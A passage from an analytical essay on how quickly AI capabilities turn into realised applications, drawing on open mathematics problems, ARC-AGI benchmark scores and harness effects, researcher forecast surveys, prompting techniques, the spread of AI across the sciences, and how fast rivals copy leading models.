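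Some results also depended on others in the same release. One is about whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The obvious way to extend that result to fractions was to define the whole numbers within the fractions using a certain kind of formula, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a formula and relies on two other results from the release. Arthur and Polak's program could not build a complicated circuit when nothing made it keep the simpler ones along the way. OpenAI's model, or whoever set its problems, evidently overcame that obstacle at least once.

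The solution rate for open problems does not apply to AI applications in general, because mathematicians choose their problems carefully. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, points out that anyone can generate unlimited open problems, but most are either too easy or too far out of reach of known techniques to be worth attention. The good ones lie close to what people can already do, and Tao worries that AI is using them up like a non-renewable resource. A list of valuable things that people want from AI is not filtered this way, and could easily include many that are far beyond current capabilities.

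### What the failures mean

About 3,600 of OpenAI's problems remain. Some may need a further breakthrough, but one failed prompt is weak evidence of that.

If the model had the same 9.3 per cent chance of progress on every problem each time it tried, seven tries would be enough for about half of the 4,000, and 24 tries for about 90 per cent. If instead it were certain to succeed on 372 and had no chance on the others, more tries would achieve nothing. Both assumptions give 372 successes on the first try. Schaeffer and colleagues' results on repeated attempts suggest something in between, with a long tail of problems on which the chance is tiny. OpenAI could find out by retrying each failure ten times with the same model. If a failed attempt costs as much as Leech and colleagues estimate for a success, that would take between about $4 million and $36 million, which a company of its size could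 afford.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly a failure can go out of date. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. In October OpenAI's model proved that there are none in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Mathematicians could previously rule out only a narrowing sliver at each edge. Leech and colleagues explain that the new result limits the difference between the number of primes below x and the predicted value to at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^80 that still allows an error of around 10^70, while the full hypothesis would allow only about 10^40.

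Tim Santens, another of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts, had thought of this result as "complete science fiction". OpenAI did not obtain it with its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. Extra effort with the same model may therefore have produced one of the best results in the release.

djbinder reports that on 20 November, about six weeks later, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models. In October a forecaster could have argued that even a major effort by a leading model had failed to prove the full hypothesis, so a proof would need a further breakthrough. Anthropic may have had such a breakthrough, or it may only have had a slightly better model and an expert to guide it.

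### Benchmarks

A benchmark is also a list of targets written in advance, and it includes a pass mark. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles that François Chollet and colleagues designed to be manageable for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unexplained change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, when Chollet and colleagues published their paper. xAI's Grok 4 reached about 16 per cent that July, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro about 54 per cent in December. Most of the rise took place in the nine months to February 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85 per cent. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent.

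The organisers had said at the start that making existing systems larger would not be enough and that the puzzles called for new ideas. Either they were wrong or the ideas came within months. We can't tell which from the scores, because between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra the companies changed model size, data and training methods together and published few details. One way to find out would be to train a model with the methods of early 2025 and the computing power of late 2026. If it also scored above 90 per cent, the puzzles needed no further breakthrough. Only a few companies could afford this experiment, and they have little reason to run it.

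The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built simulated company networks to see whether models can break into them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. Eight months later, on 1 December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network, unaided, in every run they completed, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed. This first demonstration took place under favourable conditions. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders responded to the attack, and a mistake in the setup gave the models some extra access at the start.

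Breaking into a network takes many steps in a row, so steady gains in reliability can take a system from never succeeding to always succeeding, as with the 20-step job described earlier. An all-or-nothing score hides those gains and makes the change look like the effect of a new method, so it is unsuitable for counting breakthroughs.

Benchmarks probably also overstate the usual speed of closure. Companies compete on them in public, so they get more effort than any other targets in AI. An obvious application that isn't used to rank companies, such as software for small claims courts, may take years longer to build even if it is no harder.

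### What researchers expected

AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do particular tasks. The first survey had 352 respondents and covered 32 tasks. It took place a year before Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, so its list of tasks is older than the method behind most of the later successes.

| Task | Median date given in 2016 | What happened |
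|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game *Angry Birds* | 2019 | People were still winning the annual contest in the early 2020s |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program called Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Robots could fold it by 2024, but more slowly |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do roughly this in 2021 |
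| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 beat the standard human score in 57 games in 2020 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | ChatGPT could by about the end of 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | A DeepSeek model beat the top human score on the 2024 paper in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | 2059 | AI proved many in 2026, mostly on questions that people had chosen |

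Several of these outcomes only approximately meet the survey's strict conditions. For example, Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker. But the predicted order was clearly wrong, since the researchers expected AI to master *Angry Birds* 31 years before the Putnam, and it did well at the Putnam first. This may be entirely because hardly anyone has tried to build an AI that masters *Angry Birds*.

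The respondents in 2016 couldn't know what the next breakthrough would be, so these errors don't refute the claim that obvious applications are predictable. The later surveys are a fairer test. Researchers answered the second in the summer of 2022, five years after the transformer and two years after GPT-3, a large language model that could write passable prose and simple code. By the third, in October 2023, most of the dates had moved earlier. The main method had not changed, but the respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the applications of large language models had been obvious from the method, seeing them work should not have changed so many minds.

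The 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, added harder tasks. Its median forecast was 22 years for proving theorems worthy of top journals, and 27 years for solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved after three years. The respondents expected it to be 17 years before AI could wire a new house, and nothing so far suggests that it will happen sooner.

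The largest clear errors are in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. That fits the view that training on checkable tasks was a breakthrough in its own right. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model trained mainly in this way, in September 2024, so the respondents in 2023 could not have taken it into account. The announcement reported large gains on contest mathematics, and readers could have named open problems as a later target. The wave of solutions came about two years after o1 and nine years after the transformer. Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about this in the autumn of 2024, so we can't say whether they would have expected the problems to be solved.

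### Seven feats said to need a breakthrough

In December 2023 a participant in an online forum made predictions that test capability closure almost directly. They listed seven feats that they thought AI would not achieve without a breakthrough substantially more significant than the invention of transformers, and stated how confident they were about each.

| Feat | Confidence that it needs such a breakthrough | Position in December 2026 |
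|---|---|---|
| Inventing new things in science and technology roughly as people do, without special design for the task | 80% | Probably achieved |
| Advising company executives on strategy, routinely and as a full adviser | 75% | Undecidable |
| Advising politicians in the same way | 72% | Undecidable |
| Learning to drive from a human teacher, in about as many lessons as a person needs | 67% | No known case |
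| Winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after seeing only as many problems as a contestant does | 65% | No known case |
| Playing *Diplomacy*, a board game of negotiation, better than people after as many games as a human player | 60% | No known case |
| Playing Go better than people after as many games as a human player | 55% | No known case |

The first prediction has probably failed. OpenAI's model solved most of its problems from a short prompt, and Willison also mentions that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview discovered weaknesses in cryptography. A defender of the prediction could reply that mathematics and code-breaking are too narrow to count as inventing things "in science and technology", or that a sufficiently large breakthrough did happen after 2023. The obvious candidate is training on checkable tasks, which has mattered a great deal, but few people would call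 it substantially more significant than the transformer, which these models still use.

The two predictions about advice can't be scored, because nobody defined "routinely" or "full-fledged advisor". Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, but that probably doesn't fulfil the predictions.

The last four targets all limit how much data the system may learn from. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, but they had learned from vastly more mathematics than any teenager, so their results don't count. The author may well be right that learning from so little needs a major new idea. But companies can usually get more data and have little reason to accept the limit, so we can learn almost nothing about closure from the absence of these feats.

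The stated confidences add up to 4.74, so the author expected about four or five of the predictions to hold and two or three to fail. The one probable failure so far is consistent with that. However, the predictions have no deadline, so the four whose targets nobody has achieved can still fail, and no one will ever be able to declare them correct.

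## Experiments on unused ability in released models

A low benchmark score can mean that a model is unable to do the tasks, or that people are using it badly. Researchers can tell which by keeping the trained model the same, changing only how they use it (for example, the wording of the request or the software that stores its notes), and running the test again. If the score rises a lot, the model had unused ability, which forecasters call capability overhang.

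The date of a gain matters as much as its size. Capability closure predicts gains like a new technique tripling a model's score a week after release. If the same technique is found two years later, some of the model's applications were within reach all that time and nobody realised them. A large gain proves that the model had unused ability, but the lack of one may only mean that nobody has tried the right technique yet, so measured gains are lower bounds on unused ability.

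### Asking the same model differently

In May 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. They found that it did better when the request began with some solved examples, a technique they called few-shot prompting. The examples raised its accuracy from 34 to 80 per cent at adding three-digit numbers, and from 64 to 71 per cent on trivia questions. The same paper introduced the model and the technique, so there was no delay between the two.

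In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains solved examples with the reasoning behind each answer, and the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems that take several steps. In a later version of the paper, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM solved 18 per cent of the problems when given eight examples with only the answers, and 57 per cent when the same examples included the reasoning.

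In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the model did not need the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, and a version of GPT-3 improved from 18 to 79 per cent on one set of arithmetic problems and from 10 to 41 per cent on GSM8K. Other phrases with the same meaning worked nearly as well. "Let's think about this logically" gave almost 75 per cent on the first set, while "Abrakadabra!" gave less than 16, slightly worse than adding nothing.

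Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, had found the technique much earlier. In July 2020, they noticed that the model did arithmetic better if a character in the story explained each step, and they posted examples online. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell described the technique in a paper in February 2021 and suggested the opening "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". The technique was therefore discovered about two months after GPT-3's publication, described in a paper after nine months, and thoroughly tested on benchmarks after 20 months.

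The evidence is mixed on whether asking a language model to show its working was an obvious idea. A model reads everything it has written before choosing the next word, so it can use written steps as scratch paper, and teachers already tell schoolchildren to show their working. Hobbyists found the technique within weeks, with no special training. But Brown and colleagues never asked the model to show its working, although they devoted a section of their paper to arithmetic and had good reason to want a better result.

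The trick was probably "obvious to try", in the patent-law sense, but few people would have expected it to triple a score. Part of the delay also came from limited access to large models. Small models gain little or nothing from chain-of-thought prompting, and few researchers could use a large one. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021. Staff at OpenAI and Google did have large models, but they still took more than a year to measure something that game players already knew.

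### How much training a trick is worth

A ten-point gain on arithmetic may be a larger or smaller improvement than a ten-point gain on trivia. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for comparing such gains, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model was trained with an amount of computation C and a trick raises its score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C′ is the computation needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the trick.

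Chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K is a simple example. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM solved 30 per cent of the problems with this prompting, while the 540-billion-parameter version solved 18 per cent without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so training computation was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and the larger model took about nine times as much. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore raised the smaller model's score at least as much as a ninefold increase in training computation would have. It required no extra training, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that each answer takes up to ten times as much computation because the model writes more.

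Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The computation used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year in the early 2020s, and at that pace increases of those sizes take roughly 14 and 26 months. But a technique usually helps with only a few kinds of task, whereas more training helps with nearly all of them.

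The highest and lowest estimates are less informative. One model got no better at translation even when it could use a translation program. Training GPT-3 on human demonstrations and ratings improved its ability to follow instructions more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but the test measured almost exactly what the training had rewarded. Several of the techniques, including that one, adjust the model slightly, typically for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost, so the model isn't strictly held fixed. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate.

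The calculated gains from chain-of-thought prompting were smaller with data from newer models. Companies have since trained models to reason at length without being asked, so this ability no longer goes unused.

The unit also doesn't work for AI agents. A bare language model can't synthesise a chemical or play Minecraft at all, so there is no C′ to estimate. These are the cases where a change in use creates a new application instead of improving an old one. Gains for agents have to be measured by raw scores instead. In late 2025, for instance, the company Poetiq wrote software that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro draft, check and revise its answers to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Within weeks of the model's release, the score rose from 31 to 54 per cent, at almost 40 times the cost per puzzle.

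### ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent gains come from the next test in that series, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of simple games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most seven kinds of action, including an undo and a click. It receives no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels. To rule out lucky wins, the designers checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the first.

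The score depends on efficiency as well as success. To get 100 per cent, a system has to complete every level of every game in no more actions than a typical person playing for the first time. The foundation has published one set of games, but official scores come from a separate, unpublished set.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, people could solve all its games, but no leading AI model scored as much as 1 per cent. Of the next releases, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent.

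OpenAI's staff were puzzled by Sol's low score, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the software also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI enabled one setting that kept the reasoning and another that had the model summarise old material. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

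Others got much further with the same model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness (the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its memory). Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4 per cent on the public games with Schema, and a pair of Claude models scored 99 per cent. These scores are somewhat generous, because when a game went badly, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, later got 99.95 per cent with Claude Opus 5, whose official score was about 30.

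In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize tested it on two setups. On the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on the adapter. The whole test cost about $26,000 on the standard setup and $19,000 on the adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter.

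In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 per cent. It did so with the adapter, and scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2 per cent.

| Model | Standard setup | Changed setup | What changed | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | Kept reasoning, summaries | Public |
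| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 95.4% | Schema | Public |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Provider adapter | Unpublished |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Provider adapter | Unpublished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Provider adapter | Unpublished |

### What the gap means

The 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra can't come from the model, since both runs used the same one. It can't come from practice on similar games during training either, because that would help in both setups. But such practice may explain part of the rise in scores over time. The public games have been available since March, and the ARC Prize Foundation believes that models had already learned from many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. Gemini 3, for example, used the earlier tests' code numbers for colours, although nobody had told it what they were.

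But a gap between setups does not always indicate an unrealised application. OpenAI already used both of its settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and had trained its models to work with them. Anyone who gave Sol a long task in Codex was benefiting from the ability, which went unused only in the test. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that its official scores use a standard approach without any company's own settings, to keep the comparison fair. That is a reasonable way to rank models, but it shows poorly what they can do, and a forecaster who took the 7.8 per cent as a measure of Sol's ability would have been badly wrong.

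Schema is a harder case, because it adds a method for working out rules as well as a better memory. If that method is a further idea, the 95 per cent is partly due to a small breakthrough by Zeng and colleagues rather than to Sol's unused ability. Some evidence suggests the method was closer to routine work. The team that won the foundation's first mid-year prize, for entries up to the end of June, also had a model play by writing and running code. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra later did something similar in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. It wrote a solver for a maze game, then added separate programs for combat and for moving guards.

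*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, running a freely available model on a single graphics card with no internet access. The agent acts in short bursts and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. Routine engineering usually works this way, but so does a search through a large number of combinations, which can take years even if none of the parts is new, as the model of pairings showed.

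Sol got its first official score in July, and by the end of that month two groups had found most of what it was missing. Few applications attract so much effort, though. Faisal counts 8,466 teams in the year's two ARC competitions, which awarded nearly $1 million, and the AI companies wanted good scores for their own reasons. The players of AI Dungeon had no prize to win or benchmark score to report, and no one tested their discovery thoroughly for a year and a half.

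It is also unclear how much of Astra's ability was new in September. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the standard setup, but in July Sol with Schema had done almost as well as Astra, at least on games that Schema's developers could see while building it. The foundation could find out by running Sol with Schema on the unpublished games. If it scored above 90 per cent there too, Sol already had most of the ability to play these games, and newer training mainly removed the need for outside help. If it scored 40 per cent, much of Schema's success depended on the public games, and Astra can do something that Sol could not.

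## Publication counts and the speed of copying

The groups that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores so quickly were competing on a public ranking. A geologist or doctor who could use a new AI method usually has no such reason to hurry. Published papers give a rough record of how long methods take to reach such researchers, and release dates show how long AI companies take to copy each other.

### From computer science to other fields

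Deep learning spread through computer science within a few years of AlexNet. *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) analysed about 134,000 computer science and machine learning papers from the preprint server arXiv. An algorithm sorted the words in the abstracts into 28 topics, and a paper counted as deep learning if either of two topics with terms such as "neural network" was prominent in it. The share of such papers rose from 3 per cent before 2012 to 15 per cent afterwards, with increases in almost every branch of computer science.

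Other sciences were much slower. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, derived 30 search terms from arXiv abstracts and searched for them in Web of Science, an index of journals and conference proceedings. They found 260,459 documents from 1990 to 2018. In 2018, six years after AlexNet, these made up 2.6 per cent of papers in technology (which includes computer science), 1 per cent in the physical sciences and 0.3 per cent in the life sciences and medicine. These figures overstate the use of deep learning, because most of the documents matched "neural network", which also covers the small networks of the 1990s. Only 15,085 contained the phrase "deep learning". But the share in the life sciences grew by 47 per cent between 2017 and 2018, and at that pace it would have reached about 1 per cent in 2021.

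Later studies cover AI in general, and their figures depend heavily on what they count. *Oil & Water?* (Duede, Dolan and colleagues, 2024) searched for a list of AI terms in the abstracts of about 77 million papers, published from 1985 to 2022 in 20 fields. The share with at least one term grew about thirteenfold, to nearly 9 per cent in 2022. This share includes papers that only discuss AI, such as a philosophy article on the ethics of AI.

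*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) separates papers that use AI from those that only discuss it. A language model extracted the sentences about methods from the abstracts of 227 million works from 1960 to 2024 and classified whether any of the methods was AI. Human coders checked 911 abstracts and found that about 86 per cent of the papers the model had labelled as using AI did use it. The table gives the results, with shares calculated out of the papers that report any research method.

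| Fields | Start of steep growth | Years after AlexNet | Share using AI in 2024 | Leading field in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | About 2015 | 3 | 10.7% | Computer science, 23.5% |
| Life sciences | About 2016 | 4 | 4.4% | Neuroscience, 10% |
| Health sciences | About 2016 | 4 | 3.8% | Cardiology, 5.4% |
| Social sciences and humanities | About 2016 | 4 | 2.8% | Business and accounting, 5.7% |

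If "substantial use" means the start of steep growth, it took three or four years from 2012. If it means one paper in ten, the physical sciences and engineering took about 12 years to reach it, and the other three groups had not reached it by 2024.

The shares are quite uncertain, since abstracts often leave out the methods. When Castro-Torres and colleagues analysed the full text of about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS One*, they found AI in 7.6 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent when they used only the abstracts. The trend is more reliable, because both measures rose steeply after 2019.

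Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, also found a jump in 2015. They searched titles and abstracts from 1990 to 2025 for 255 techniques and collected 4.9 million papers. Their total is a poor measure of new AI because the most common technique was logistic regression, a statistical method decades older than deep learning. The trends for single techniques are more useful. The share of these papers mentioning convolutional networks levelled off in about 2021 and then declined, while large language models rose steeply from 2022.

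The nine years from AlexNet to the plateau in convolutional networks' share of papers may not be a closure lag. Researchers were switching to transformers for many of the same tasks, so the plateau may reflect the arrival of a better method rather than a lack of new uses for convolutional networks. The total number of papers was also growing rapidly, so the number on convolutional networks could have kept rising even as their share fell.

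### Why it took three or four years

Some scientists began almost immediately. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (2026) identified 4,656 natural-science papers that used deep learning. The earliest dates from 2009, and the number has grown every year since 2012. The steep growth across science came later, at about the time the method became easier to use. For example, Google released its free TensorFlow library in November 2015, which let a biologist train a network without writing the underlying calculations. The dates alone can't prove that easier software caused the growth, but if it was the main cause, much of the wait was for a complementary input.

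A tool that needs no programming spreads much faster. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimated from changes in word frequencies that authors had used language models in 15 per cent of civil engineering abstracts in 2024 and 27 per cent in 2025. Adoption also differed between fields. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), the share of papers containing "underscore", a word that language models overuse, rose about 37-fold in computer science between 2022 and 2024, but less than sixfold in the arts and humanities.

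Researchers can adopt a writing tool quickly without changing the research they do. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found few breaks in pre-2023 trends, apart from changes in how often some words appear.

Newer methods also seem to spread faster than older ones. *Innovation adoption* (Zhai, Ding and Zhang, 2021) traced citations through 2018 for seven algorithms published between 1990 and 2014. Several, including latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA, 2003), find the topics in a collection of texts. Citations of the oldest algorithms built up over many years and then declined, while citations of the two newest, which represent words as lists of numbers, rose sharply almost at once. Some of this difference probably comes from the growth of science, since a method published in 2013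 had many more potential citers than one published in 1990.

Zhai and colleagues also used joint authorship to estimate who had learned each algorithm from whom. LDA passed through at least 11 successive layers of co-authors in computer science and engineering, but at most seven in history and art. Their example of a distant use is a 2018 study, published 15 years after LDA's invention, in which geologists and a computer scientist applied it to the chemical composition of rocks. But Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) found in *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* that people who develop AI rarely collaborate with people who apply it. Smaller versions of the delay with Gallager's decoding algorithm may therefore be common.

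### Attempts and successes

A paper count measures attempts, so a paper about training a network to predict earthquakes adds one to the total whether or not the predictions are good. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that papers using AI were substantially more likely to be retracted than other papers, except in some of the physical sciences and engineering. A growing count may therefore include a growing number of failures.

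The count also doesn't measure how many different applications there are. A thousand papers on finding tumours in scans might represent one obvious application, and a single paper on rocks might represent another. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that research using AI is concentrated in relatively few topics, which suggests that the number of applications has grown more slowly than the number of papers.

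A low share doesn't prove that closure is slow either. If AI could help with only 3 per cent of the questions in a field, a share of 3 per cent would mean that researchers had already tried it on all of them. A lasting plateau would be some evidence that a field had reached this point, but Castro-Torres and colleagues found that recent growth was exponential in nearly all of the 46 fields they examined, with mathematics the clearest exception. Either researchers were still realising the obvious applications of deep learning 12 years after AlexNet, or later breakthroughs such as the transformer kept adding new ones. Publication counts can't distinguish these explanations unless they track each method and each use separately.

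### How rivals copied o1

Copying between AI companies is easier to date. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning and that accuracy improved with more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not publish instructions for reproducing the training, and it hid most of the reasoning from users.

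DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model of the same type, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025, with a paper explaining its training. The model attempts a problem with a known answer many times, and a program scores each solution 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If four of 16 solutions are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct solution is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the words in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. In DeepSeek's experiment with this training alone, accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 16 to 71 per cent.

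| Model | Company | Released | Days after o1's preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

Some of these companies may have started before September 2024, so the table gives the time to a rival product, not necessarily the time spent copying. Even so, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* notes that DeepSeek released a reasoning model sooner than many American companies. DeepSeek also had to work out a method itself. The R1 paper describes two more elaborate approaches that did not work well, one that scored each step of the reasoning and one that used tree search, as AlphaGo had.

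Within days of DeepSeek publishing its training method, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used a similar one to teach a small model to play an arithmetic game, for about $30 of computing.

### The gap between open and closed models

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. The companies with the best models mostly keep theirs closed, so the gap between open and closed models is a regular measure of how quickly others catch up with them.

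*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first closed model that had scored at least as high on an index of AI ability. By this measure, the best open model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. At their releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175.

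The method can understate the delay. If an open model scores just above one closed model and well below the next, Raschka starts counting from the release of the better closed model, which the open one has not matched. He counts 71 days for Llama 3.1, starting from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024. SemiAnalysis, using different tests, found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, a delay of seven months. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a score privately before they release anything.

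The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that in October 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored as well on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the institute's own tests and found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months in most of 2025.

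Other estimates of the gap vary with the test used. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on a general index, but about seven months on reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, puts it at 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

*How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and reports that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or on very similar ones, so the public tests probably make copying look faster than it is. Overall, rivals take roughly three to ten months to match a leading model, depending on the task.

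These gaps reflect everything a company does to improve a model, including using more data, computing power and new methods. Copying can also involve distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. A company that trains its model on a rival's answers has not shown that it could have found the rival's method itself.

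### Two theorems proved again

Mathematical results are a simpler case, because a published proof can be reused without distillation. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2^n steps, and the best known algorithms took about 1.31^n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which no algorithm can solve every case in fewer than about c^n steps, for some fixed number c greater than 1.

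On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The new algorithm's running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, as in 2^√n, for example. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's refutation included a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

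Anthropic also posted a refutation, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, so this was a second, independent discovery. Like other discoveries made twice, it shows only that the result was within the field's reach.

The second case is the multiplication of two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers). The school method takes about n^3 operations. Decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, but between 1990 and 2024 it fell by only about 0.004. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that outside researchers have since proved this result again. A second OpenAI paper, in November, proved that no method can have a lower exponent, but the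 outside proofs don't cover this limit.

### What fast copying shows

The people who simplified the refutation in late October presumably knew almost as much complexity theory in September. In between, they learned that the hypothesis was false and saw a complete proof. Their speed shows that the result was easy to understand and rework once somebody had found it. Calling it obvious for that reason would repeat the mistake of Mandel's mock jurors, who had seen the inventor's solution.

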